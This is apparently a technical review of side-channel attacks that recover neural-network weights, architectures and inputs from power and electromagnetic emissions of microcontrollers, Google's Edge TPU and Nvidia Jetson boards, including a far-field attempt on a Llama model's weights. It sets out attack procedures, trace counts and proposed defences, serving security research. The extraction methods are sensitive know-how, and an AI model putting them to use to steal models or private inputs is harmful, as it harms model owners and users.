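The average error in the digit classifier's weights was about 0.0025. The convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, used integer arithmetic, which reduced the number of candidates but made them harder to tell apart. When the chip stored the product as a full-size integer, the best correlation was only about 0.1, and the attack needed around 50,000 traces. When the software shortened the product to 8 bits before storing it, the correlation rose to 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs.

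These accuracy figures deserve some caution because the evidence for recovering single weights is much stronger than the evidence for copying whole networks. Later researchers have pointed out that CSI NN explains in detail how to recover one weight but not how the team extended this to a whole network, and that it doesn't cover the recovery of biases. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath et al., 2026), which Batina co-wrote, counts CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a small number of weights from shallow layers.

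### Why the order matters

CSI NN could treat each product separately because the chip wrote each one to memory. Other programs write only the running total in the accumulator. If z is that total and it starts at zero, then

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢxᵢ

To predict the leakage for the second weight, the attacker has to know the total after the first product, and therefore the first weight. Recovering the third weight requires knowing the first two, and so on through the neuron.

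In the earlier tie between 3 and 6, suppose the true first weight is 3, the second is 1, and both inputs are 1. The total goes from 3 to 4, or 100 in binary, which has a single 1. An attacker who had settled on 6 would predict a total of 7, or 111, for the correct second weight. That prediction has three 1s, so the correct candidate now looks wrong, and another may fit better by chance. The attacker can also use the running total to catch the mistake, by keeping both 3 and 6 as candidates and attacking the second weight under each. The correct first weight should produce the higher correlation.

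As in the timing attack, the attacker has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, so one badly wrong weight spoils the predictions for every neuron that uses the affected neuron's output. A small error does less harm because it mostly affects the last few bits of each total. Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding often removes such errors, but recovery still failed in the deep layers of larger networks.

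### Full-precision weights on a Cortex-M7

In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) try to recover weights as exactly as possible. Approximate weights are enough for an attacker who only wants a network that performs well, but a clone that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, requires more precision.

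They targeted an Arm Cortex-M7, a more powerful microcontroller with a floating-point unit, and measured its emissions without opening the package. The chip performed each multiplication in hardware and the ReLU always took the same time, so there were no timing differences for the attacks in *Leaky Nets* to exploit, but CPA still worked. This suggests that a floating-point unit wouldn't protect the weights on a space-grade processor such as the GR740 from CPA, though nobody in this line of work has tested one.

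A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, too many to test against thousands of traces. Joud and colleagues left the sign for later and narrowed the search in stages. They started with the 65,536 combinations of the 8 exponent bits and the top 8 mantissa bits, with the remaining bits set to zero. They discarded values outside a plausible range, such as 0 to 5, and kept the few candidates with the highest correlations. They then tested closely spaced values around each candidate, and repeated this step twice with finer spacing. In their simulations, the width of the search interval shrank from 5 to 0.05, then to 0.001 and 0.00002.

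On the real chip, the attack recovered a weight of 0.793281 to within about 4 × 10⁻⁸, less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size. It used 3,000 traces, each the average of 50 recordings, for a total of 150,000 recordings. In simulations, the method came within a millionth of the true weight 94% of the time at the lowest noise level and 87% at the highest.

The set-up favoured the attacker in other ways. The team wrote its own software and compiled it without optimisation, so the chip saved every result to memory. The team also assumed the attacker knew the architecture. Neurons were hard to pick out by eye in the M7's traces, so the attacker needed a second, similar device to learn when each operation happened.

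### Signs, layers and biases

Joud and colleagues then moved from single multiplications to whole neurons, where the software saved only the running total. They recovered all four weights of a test neuron to within 4 × 10⁻⁷. They also had trouble with signs. After a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, so a hidden neuron's product always has the same sign as its weight. A floating-point number stores its sign in a single bit, so each product for a weight of −0.5 has one more 1 bit than the matching product for +0.5. This adds 1 to every nonzero prediction, and correlation ignores a constant difference, so the two signs are hard to tell apart.

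The attacker can use the running total to recover the signs. If two weights have the same sign, the second product increases the size of the total, and if they have opposite signs, it reduces it. With products of 6 and 5, for example, the total is either 11 or 1 in size, and the two cases leak differently. The attacker can work through the neuron this way and find each sign relative to the first. Either the recovered signs or their opposites are then correct, and the output of the ReLU shows which. In simulations of 5,000 neurons, the method assigned 91.6% of the signs correctly but got every sign right in only 78.8% of the neurons. One wrong sign is a large error, so failing on one neuron in five would do serious damage in a deep network.

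To recover a full layer, an attacker must also work out which weight belongs to which neuron. All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so CPA on one input produces several strong candidates, one for each neuron. The chip computes the neurons in turn, so the candidates peak at different times, and an attacker who knows the order can match each one to its neuron. The team recovered all 20 weights of a five-neuron layer, including their signs, with errors of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

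The largest test had five layers and 64 weights, and the team recovered all of them with a worst error of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. But they made up the weights instead of training them, all 64 were positive, and the network had no biases. The test shows that an attack can work through several layers if it recovers the weights precisely and nothing else goes wrong.

Recovering biases remained an unsolved problem. A weight multiplies an input, so the attacker can see its effect change from one input to the next, but a bias adds the same amount every time. Floating-point addition makes recovery harder because the chip aligns the exponents of two numbers before adding them, and if one is much smaller, some or all of its digits are lost. When the weighted sum is far larger than the bias, little of the bias is left to leak. In simulations that added the bias last, among parameters whose signs the attack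 got right, 96.8% of the weights but only 35.8% of the biases came within a thousandth of the true value. If the program instead starts the running total at the bias, the attacker can't isolate the first weight, and the method doesn't work without modification.

Joud and colleagues suggest choosing inputs that keep the weighted sum small. This seems practical in the first layer, where the attacker controls the inputs directly, but much harder in deeper layers. In *Power Analysis of Floating-Point Operations for Leakage Resistance Evaluation*, Nozaki and Kobara (2024) have since studied CPA on both weights and biases, and conclude that floating-point numbers require different methods from those used on ciphers.

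### Learning the leakage in advance

CPA assumes that leakage rises or falls with the Hamming weight, whereas a profiled attack measures the relationship beforehand. In October 2026, Fillo and colleagues used a profiled attack to recover a complete 32-bit weight from power traces of a Cortex-M4.

For profiling, they loaded the chip with 500 sets of random weights in turn and recorded 100 traces for each, 50,000 in total. They knew the first weight in each set, so they could calculate its product with the input and group the traces by the product's Hamming weight. For each group, they stored the average power at five instants during and after the multiplication. These averages, together with a measure of the noise, are the templates. Because all the other weights changed too, the templates did not depend on any particular network.

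They then fixed the weights and treated the first one as unknown. For each candidate, they calculated which group each trace should belong to and how probable the measured power would be for that group. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

L(w) = Σ log p(tᵢ | HW(w·xᵢ))

where tᵢ now stands for all five measurements in a trace. The highest score wins. The noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring groups, so a single trace says little, but the evidence adds up.

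Like Joud and colleagues, the team searched in stages for the true weight, 1.43. The first stage tested 40,001 values between −2 and 2, and the six best candidates were close to 1.43, its negative, and its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the halved values leak almost the same way as the true weight. In one sequence of traces, the attack ruled out the 1,024 32-bit numbers nearest the true weight after 7 traces, but it kept choosing 1/256 of the true weight until it had 446 traces.

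That sequence was unusually difficult. The team repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 traces, and counted a success only if all 32 bits were correct:

| Traces used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 38 | 64% |
| 73 | 88% |
| 171 | 99% |
| 263 or more | 100% |

Profiling has two advantages over plain CPA. It combines several instants in the trace and gives less weight to the noisier ones. It also retains the absolute level of the power, which correlation discards, so it should be able to detect a weight's sign even when all the inputs are positive and the sign only shifts the power by a constant. How much either advantage contributed here is unclear, because Fillo and colleagues did not run CPA on the same traces. The average power in their templates changed almost linearly with the Hamming weight, as CPA assumes, and the correlations at the five instants had magnitudes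 between 0.74 and 0.93. Plain CPA might have done nearly as well on such a clean signal.

Profiling requires a second device of the same type that the attacker can load with chosen weights. In this experiment, the same board served as both devices and was reprogrammed between the two phases, so the templates fitted the target as closely as possible. Fillo and colleagues leave other boards and other measurement sessions to future work. Even a small shift in the absolute power level between a development kit and a flight computer could cancel the advantage of knowing that level.

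The chosen weight was also the easiest in the network to recover, because it takes part in the first multiplication, where the attacker selects the input and has no earlier total to account for. In later layers, an attacker with templates would still have to recover the weights in order.

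## Reading a network's architecture and inputs from Google's Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU, the chip on NASA's SC-LEARN card, performs thousands of multiplications at once, while a microcontroller performs one at a time. A microcontroller's maker also publishes its instruction set, but Google does not disclose the Edge TPU's instructions, its internal design or how its compiler works. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) still recovered the architecture of networks running on the chip from its electromagnetic emissions, though not their weights. The North Carolina State University team, whose paper appeared in December 2024, believes this is the first model-stealing attack on the Edge TPU.

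### Why the chip is harder to attack

The team first had to work out basic facts that a microcontroller's manual would supply. They took the fan and heat sink off a Coral Dev Board, a development kit with an Edge TPU, and scanned the chip's surface with a small probe to find where it emitted most strongly. A peak at 500 megahertz looked like the clock frequency. Earlier researchers had assumed that the chip contains a 64-by-64 grid of multipliers. If each one performs a multiplication and an addition on every tick, the total is

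64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second

which matches the 4 trillion that Google advertises.

The grid also protects the weights. Suppose all 4,096 multipliers contribute equally and independently to a measurement. The correlation between one multiplier's activity and the total is then 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of what it would be if that multiplier worked alone, so an attacker would need about 64², or 4,096, times as many traces. A real chip won't match this estimate exactly, since a probe near the surface picks up some multipliers more than others. But *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes from existing research that total power draw or overall emissions can't effectively reveal the weights of an unknown network on a highly parallel accelerator.

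Architecture is easier to read because it affects the whole grid of multipliers at once. A layer's dimensions determine how long the multipliers stay busy and how often they pause for new data, and both are visible in the outline of a single trace.

### Matching one layer at a time

Earlier attacks on architectures mostly trained a classifier on traces from known networks, so they could fail on a layer that was not in the training set. Kurian and colleagues instead listed the layers that a network on the Edge TPU might plausibly contain:

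| Layer type | Settings | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution (slides filters across an image) | 9 filter counts × 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating edges | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (one filter per channel) | 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating edges | 48 |
| Pooling (shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values) | 6 patch sizes × 2 ways of merging × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating edges | 48 |
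| Fully connected (every neuron receives every input) | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| **Total** | | **5,528** |

An attacker can't identify each layer just by comparing its part of the victim's trace with 5,528 stored patterns, because a layer's emissions also depend on how much data the previous layers pass to it. The paper compares two identical pooling layers, one after a convolution with 8 filters and the other after a convolution with 32. The pooling layer after the 32-filter convolution receives about four times as much data, and its trace looks very different. A classifier trained in advance would therefore have to learn 5,528², or about 31 million, combinations for two layers and about 169 billion for three.

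The team avoided this by identifying the first layer before considering the second. They recorded one trace of the victim network, then ran each candidate for the first layer on a device they controlled and recorded its emissions. These recordings are called templates, and the method is called online because the attacker makes them during the attack. The team slid each template along the victim's trace and calculated the correlation at each position. The best match gave the layer's settings and the point in the trace where the layer started.

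For the second layer, they built 5,528 new networks that all began with the layer they had just identified, so the second layer in each received the right amount of data. They repeated this until too little of the victim's trace remained to hold another layer. This method needs 11,056 templates for two layers, instead of the 31 million needed to cover every combination. For the 28 layers of MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, it needs about 155,000, while the number of possible combinations has 105 digits.

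Recovering each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it spent making templates. At that rate, MobileNet V1 takes three and a half days and a 242-layer network takes a month. An attacker could save time by trying likely layers first. For example, designers rarely put two pooling layers in a row. But the list of candidate layers includes only filter counts that are powers of two, from 8 to 2,048, so the attacker would have to add more candidates to find a layer with 24 filters.

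### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 networks from Google's public collection for the Edge TPU, which classify images, detect objects, outline regions or estimate people's poses. These are some of the results:

| Network | Layers | Accuracy of recovered architecture |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 100% |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 99.67% |
| MobileNet V3 | 75 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 99.4% |
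| Inception V3 | 95 | 100% |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 100% |

The accuracy is the share of layer settings that the attack got right. It averaged 99.91% over 18 networks, and the attack made no mistakes on 14 of them. On MobileNet V2, which has 308 settings, the only mistake was a final layer with 963 neurons instead of 965. The accuracy does not measure how well a copy of the network would perform, though NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* is easy to misread that way because it describes recreating a stolen AI model "with 99.91% accuracy".

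The figure also leaves out some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two or more earlier layers by adding them or joining them end to end. The trace reveals that such a layer exists and that one input comes from the layer just before it, but not where any other input comes from. For additions, the team found the source by setting the weights of possible source layers to zero and checking when the addition's signal weakened. This method requires control over the victim network, and it did not work for layers that join their inputs. The accuracy tests assume that the attacker guesses all these connections correctly. A wrong guess did not stop the attack from identifying later layers, but the copied network would have the wrong connections.

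### What an architecture is worth without the weights

An attacker who has only the architecture must train the copy from scratch. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) measured how well this can work, using architectures recovered from Nvidia desktop graphics cards with a $3 magnetic sensor beside the power cable. The researchers trained seven recovered networks on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. Six came within two percentage points of the originals' accuracy, and copies of the seventh, AlexNet, were three to four points more accurate than the original.

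But the copies were trained on the same photographs as the originals. A satellite operator's labelled images may be confidential and expensive to collect, and an attacker without them would probably end up with a worse network. The stolen architecture would then save the attacker some design work, but not the main expense, which is collecting labelled images.

An architecture can also help an attacker fool the original network. The attacker trains a copy, finds small changes to an image that make the copy misclassify it, and tries the altered image on the original. The same study measured how often this succeeded, and compared the recovered architectures with other choices:

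| Original network | Copy with recovered architecture | Copy with exact architecture | Copy built as ResNet-18 | Copy built as AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 91–94% | 92% | 91% | 10% |
| ResNet-101 | 84–91% | 93% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG-11 | 62–65% | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| VGG-16 | 55–77% | 74% | 87% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 57–68% | 63% | 31% | 63% |

The recovered architectures did about as well as the exact ones and far better than a bad guess, but a good guess could do just as well. Compared with altered images from a copy with the right architecture, those made using ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-34 almost as often and VGG-16 more often. *Mercury* (2023), which attacked Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator, also found that altered images worked best when they came from a copy with the recovered architecture. Recovering the architecture therefore likely helps most against an unusual, custom-built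 network, and least against a standard one that an attacker would have tried anyway.

Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker target the weights, because the attacker can work out which part of a trace belongs to which layer. The North Carolina group used this kind of information in a later study of how strongly the Edge TPU's emissions depend on its data.

### From architecture to images

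In that study, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, compared traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. If μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of traces in each group, the test calculates

t = (μ_fixed − μ_random) / √(σ²_fixed/N_fixed + σ²_random/N_random)

By convention, a t-value beyond ±4.5 indicates a leak. With 100,000 traces of a small digit classifier, t peaked at 155 in the first layer and 312 in the second. The emissions clearly depend on the data, but the test doesn't show that anyone could recover a particular weight from them.

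The team then trained two interchangeable versions of each layer's weights and had the chip switch between them at random. The peak fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. They attribute the difference to the input, which leaks directly in the first layer whichever weights the chip uses, so hiding the weights well may still not protect the images a network processes. Using eight versions, trained to differ much more, brought most of the second layer below 4.5 in a test with 20,000 traces, but the first layer still peaked at 42.

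Pankner, Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have since reconstructed such images in *Leaking at the Edge*, presented in April 2026. Like the North Carolina team, they measured the electromagnetic emissions of a Coral Edge TPU. They combined a profiled attack with a neural network that generates an image, and designed their own loss function to score its output during training. The attack worked on several network architectures, but the abstract gives no success rate and does not name the images used.

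A generative network makes the attack's success harder to judge because it learns what images usually look like and can fill gaps in a weak signal with plausible details. A reconstructed satellite image might show a convincing road that was never there. An evaluation would need to measure how often the attack correctly recovers the details that matter to the attacker, as well as how similar the images look overall.

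### When an attacker would have access

TPUXtract requires a probe close to the chip while the victim network runs, and a way to run thousands of other networks for comparison. The attacker must know the dimensions of the input but doesn't need to see the network's output or have administrator rights on the board. In the paper, the attacker runs the victim network and the candidates on the same set-up, but Kurian says in NC State's announcement that a second device with the same specifications should be enough. The 2021 study of graphics cards supports this to some extent, since a classifier trained on one GTX 1080 card identified about 95% of the signal correctly on another.

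On a space mission, this kind of access exists mainly during ground assembly and test, when the architecture is already on the hardware. An attack in orbit would need thousands of templates, but the attacker could make them all on the ground, so only the victim's trace would have to come from the spacecraft. The paper reports 6,000 to 10,000 samples for a typical layer, so a trace of MobileNet V1 would contain roughly 170,000 to 280,000. At one byte per sample, even a slow CubeSat radio that sends 180 kilobytes per pass could return it in one or two passes. Recording the trace would be harder, because the laboratory equipment took 1.25 billion samples per second through a probe directly over the chip, and an implant would need something comparable. The flight board's emissions would also have to resemble those of the attacker's copy.

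To recover an input, an attacker can build the profile on a copy of the target on the ground but must measure the target itself while it processes the secret image. A satellite does this processing in orbit, so the attacker would need an implant or another payload close enough to pick up the signal. Both teams tested Coral development hardware on a bench, not a flight card such as SC-LEARN.

### Google's response

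The TPUXtract team reported the vulnerability to Google. Their paper thanks six Google employees for feedback and acknowledges funding from a Google research programme, but neither the paper nor the university's announcement mentions a fix or a formal reply from Google.

Google has since introduced a new design for low-power AI chips. *Coral NPU* (Rutledge, 2025) says Google is designing it to support CHERI, a technology that restricts which memory a program can access. This could stop malicious software from reading a model or a user's data on the same chip, but it would not stop a probe from picking up the chip's emissions. The announcement does not mention side channels.

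## Extracting weights from Nvidia Jetson graphics processors

Researchers had recovered network architectures from graphics processors, as others did from the Edge TPU, but had not recovered weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. They believe this was the first such attack on a graphics processor. USENIX Security published the paper in August 2025. One of the boards, the Jetson Orin Nano, is a smaller relative of the Orin AGX on the satellite YAM-9. Both boards were ordinary development kits on a laboratory bench.

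### Thirty-two threads at a time

A graphics processor runs many copies of one small program on different data. Each copy is called a thread. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. Warps run on circuits called streaming multiprocessors. On both Jetson boards, each multiprocessor can issue instructions to four warps on every clock tick. The older Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor, so 4 × 32, or 128, threads can compute at once. The Orin Nano has eight, so 1,024 threads can.

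A probe picks up all these threads together. By the same estimate as for the Edge TPU's grid of multipliers, an attacker targeting one of 128 threads would need about 128 times as many traces as if that thread ran alone.

Timing adds to the difficulty because the chip schedules warps at run time, so a given multiplication may happen at slightly different moments in different traces. The clock is also unstable, and the processor cores and operating system on the same chip add noise.

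### The running totals that BarraCUDA targets

No single instruction can add up all the products in a convolution, so each thread keeps a running total, which Horvath and colleagues call a partial sum. As on a microcontroller, the attacker uses these partial sums to recover the weights one by one by correlation. Nvidia does not publish the source code of its routines, so the team worked out from the compiled instructions which weights enter each partial sum.

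On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. One instruction multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds each product to a separate total, so each total depends on only one new weight per instruction. The team considered only values between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates for each weight.

On the Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit whole numbers, and one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products to a running total. An attacker would have to guess all four weights together, which allows 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of them to zero. With weights of 3, −2, 7 and 1 and inputs of 5, 0, 0 and 0, the total rises by 15 whatever the last three weights are, so the attacker has only 256 candidates to test for the first weight.

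The attacker also has to know when each weight leaks and where to hold the probe. To find out, they use a second board of the same type, running a network with the same architecture but with weights they choose. They record runs with one weight fixed and runs with that weight chosen at random, then use the same t-test as Kurian and colleagues to find when the weight affects the emissions.

The team removed the heat sinks and cooled the boards with a fan. On the Jetson Nano, the probe worked over several spots on the chip and between two capacitors in the power supply circuit, where it was easier to place. On the Orin Nano, this probe detected no signal from the graphics processor over the chip but picked up a usable one between three nearby capacitors.

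### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit whole number |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
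| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The parameters extracted from the Jetson Nano make up less than 0.2% of the network. They include biases, which Joud and colleagues had mostly failed to recover from a microcontroller. Horvath and colleagues targeted the change in the register when the chip adds the bias to the finished total, and identified one bias within 5 million traces. EfficientNet's convolutions normally have no biases, so they added some to the first layer for this test. On the Orin Nano, the biases were 32-bit numbers, which have too many possible values to search.

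The correct weights on the Jetson Nano stood out at a correlation of only about 0.01, according to slides for a talk on BarraCUDA (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). CSI NN needed around 50,000 traces at a correlation of about 0.1. A correlation one-tenth as large should require about 100 times as many traces, or 5 million, which is consistent with the millions that BarraCUDA used.

Running more threads did not make the attack much harder. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once instead of one, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were enough, compared with an average of 300,000 with one image. The hardware can run only so many threads at the same time, so most of the extra ones run later and lengthen the trace.

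The networks had random weights, and the team did not recover every layer in sequence. Qaiss and colleagues, who later re-examined the experiment, report that the attack used the true earlier weights and inputs at each step. They also report that a simulation under those conditions recovers about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's.

In deeper layers on the Orin Nano, the attacker can't set activations to zero directly. The team suggests instead keeping only the traces in which three of the four activations happen to be zero, which is fairly common after a ReLU, but didn't test this approach. If half of all activations were zero, independently of one another, one trace in eight would qualify, so the attacker would have to record 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 useful ones.

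Computing time limits how much of a network an attacker can extract. At five minutes per weight, 5 million weights would take one graphics card nearly 50 years. The work is easy to split among many cards, and the 2024 slides estimate the total cost at $50,000 to $60,000. Training a network of this size on an existing set of images would probably cost much less, so the attack is most useful when the attacker can't get the training data.

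### Predicting a whole warp

BarraCUDA predicts the activity of one thread and treats everything else as noise, even though other threads in the warp use the same weight with different inputs. The slides suggested that a model covering several threads might work better. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) developed one and used it to attack the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Large networks, including language models, rely heavily on Tensor Cores because they are much faster than the general-purpose cores that BarraCUDA attacked.

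In the test network, all 32 threads of a warp cooperate on each Tensor Core instruction, which multiplies the same weights by 16 different rows of inputs. Each weight therefore affects 16 totals at about the same time. The warp-level leakage model adds up the number of bits that should flip in all of them:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

where HD is the Hamming distance, and sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the values of a total before and after the instruction. If the 16 totals contribute equally and independently, this sum correlates √16, or four, times as strongly with the measurement as any one of them does. The attacker should then need one-sixteenth as many traces.

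To place the probe, the team photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon and reveals the multiprocessors underneath. The target network had two convolutional layers and 8-bit weights. The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. Some multiprocessors leaked only some of the weights, so the probe had to cover more than one.

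### Using the same weight several times

A filter slides across an image, so each of its weights is also used at several different moments in the same trace. An attack that combines several moments is called higher-order. Cryptographers mostly use such attacks against masking, a protection that splits each secret value into random shares. Here, the purpose is to get more information from each trace. For two moments, the attacker adds the two warp-level predictions, P₁ and P₂, and correlates the result with a combined measurement:

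prediction = P₁ + P₂

measurement = (t₁ + t₂)²

The team squared the measurements because this worked best in practice. With three moments combined, the attack identified one weight after about 10,000 traces.

| Attack on the Orin Nano | Traces needed per weight |
|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, one thread | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most |
| Kraken, whole warp | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| Kraken, three moments combined | About 10,000 in one example |

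The gain from the warp-level model is hard to measure. *Kraken* gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as its average number of traces and contrasts them with the "millions of traces" in *BarraCUDA*. But *BarraCUDA* needed millions mainly for the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, it averaged 300,000, so the average improved by a factor of three at most. *Kraken* attacked a harder target, since the Tensor Cores do more in parallel and the chip ran at 920 megahertz instead of 625, but it also used a better probe position. It doesn't report how the one-thread model would have performed on the same traces. The example with 10,000 traces suggests a larger gain from combining moments, but it covers only one weight.

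### Measuring from a metre away

All the attacks on Jetson boards used a probe in the near field, the region around a circuit where its electric and magnetic fields have not yet settled into an ordinary radio wave. The region farther out, where they have, is the far field. A common formula for the boundary is

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied it to the Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The chip is about 2.5 centimetres across and its clock runs at 2,565 megahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 12 centimetres. The far field would then begin about 1 centimetre from the chip.

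The team notes that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If 25 centimetres of the circuit board acted as the antenna, the same formula would put the boundary at just over a metre. Which side of the boundary a measurement falls on matters less than the distance itself, because an attacker who can measure from a metre away doesn't need to open the computer or remove a heat sink.

The clock signal works somewhat like an AM radio station, which transmits at a fixed frequency and varies the strength of the signal to carry sound. Here, the chip's activity varies the strength:

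s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the clock frequency, φ the phase and A(t) the changing strength. A radio receiver tuned to f can remove the fast oscillation and keep A(t). The team used an antenna and a software-defined radio that took 4 million samples per second, while the near-field experiment on the Orin Nano needed an oscilloscope taking 20 billion.

When the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, its emissions clearly showed how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model generated. Statistical tests also showed that the emissions changed with the model's input and with a single weight, but these tests don't recover the input or the weight.

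The team then tried to recover weights with the antenna 100 centimetres away and a pane of glass in between. They targeted one weight in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which the model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The Tensor Core instruction adds eight products at a time. The team assumed that the first seven weights were known, so the attack had to find only the eighth, from 5,106 candidates. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input.

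| Matrix | Rank of the correct weight among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| Query | 1st |
| Key | 5th |
| Value | 12th |

The attack identified one weight correctly and narrowed two others to a short list. A random guess would have about a 0.2% chance of ranking in the top 12, so the signal almost certainly contained information about the weights. At 25 centimetres without the glass, half as many traces gave better results. But the team recovered no complete row, matrix or layer at either distance, and describes the far-field attack's practical use as limited.

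An attacker who didn't know the first seven weights could try to hold their combined contribution constant and guess it as one unknown 32-bit number. With the 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight, this gives about 22 trillion combinations. Holding the contribution constant is also difficult, because a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and the attacker can choose the token but not the individual numbers. Horvath and colleagues suggest the attacker might have to force values inside the chip, for example with a laser, which would again require close access.

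### When a few weights are enough

The team points out that many attackers don't need to extract the whole model. Developers often adapt a public language model to their own task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. An attacker can download the public weights and has to extract only the addition. This would apply to a satellite operator who used LoRA to adapt a public model such as Gemma to a confidential task.

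LoRA represents the addition to a weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights, or 0.8% as many. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, one graphics card could process them in about four and a half months.

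Some developers merge the LoRA addition into W before deploying the model, which changes nearly every weight in the matrix. The attacker could still subtract the public weights from the recovered ones. In principle, 8 suitable rows and 8 suitable columns of the difference are enough to calculate the rest, although rounding and recovery errors would make this less reliable. Nobody has yet extracted a LoRA addition this way. A near-field attack on a language model also faces the same difficulty with fixed token values.

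### Proposed protections

Horvath and colleagues propose masking the weights or shuffling the order of the multiplications, so that the attacker doesn't know which one produced a given part of the trace. Either would slow the network, which may be unacceptable in a real-time system. The slides also describe a version of shuffling specific to graphics processors, in which the chip runs its warps in random order.

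A defence with less overhead is to start each running total at the bias instead of at zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 35,330 candidates for each, a simple search that now takes six minutes would take about 147 days on the same card. However, the attacker would need this longer search only once per filter and could recover the remaining weights as before. The method also doesn't work for the 8-bit networks on the Orin Nano, because they store biases in a different number format from the running totals.

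Both papers also recommend shielding. According to *Kraken*, a metal enclosure would stop far-field leakage without software changes. It would offer less protection against an attacker with physical access, who could open it. Neither paper tested any of these protections on a Jetson.

Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage.

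## Can a whole trained network be recovered?

The attacks on Jetson boards recovered weights from at most two layers of a network with random weights, but stealing a trained network requires the weights of every layer. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues, a group that includes three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, examined whether correlation power analysis can recover them all. They know of no earlier attack that recovered all the layers of a trained, realistically deep network from an edge device.

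### An attacker with perfect measurements

The study simulates an attacker who knows the network's architecture and has perfect, noise-free measurements. For each weight, a simulated trace contains the exact Hamming weight of the running total after the chip adds that weight's product, or the exact Hamming distance between the old total and the new one. If this attacker fails with a given number of traces, a real attacker using the same method and number of traces will fail too.

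As in the attacks on real chips, the attacker recovers the weights in order and uses each one to find the next, so errors carry over. In the simulation, the weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers. Earlier work on graphics processors avoided the problem of errors carrying over. In *Kraken*, for example, Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights. The simulation does not include recovering the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers.

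The main target was a public classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The study also attacked two larger image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and for comparison the encryption standard AES. These are the results with the Hamming distance:

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces for exact recovery | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
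| AES, first round | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | n/a |
| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | More than 150,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | Not achieved | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | Not achieved | More than 200,000 |

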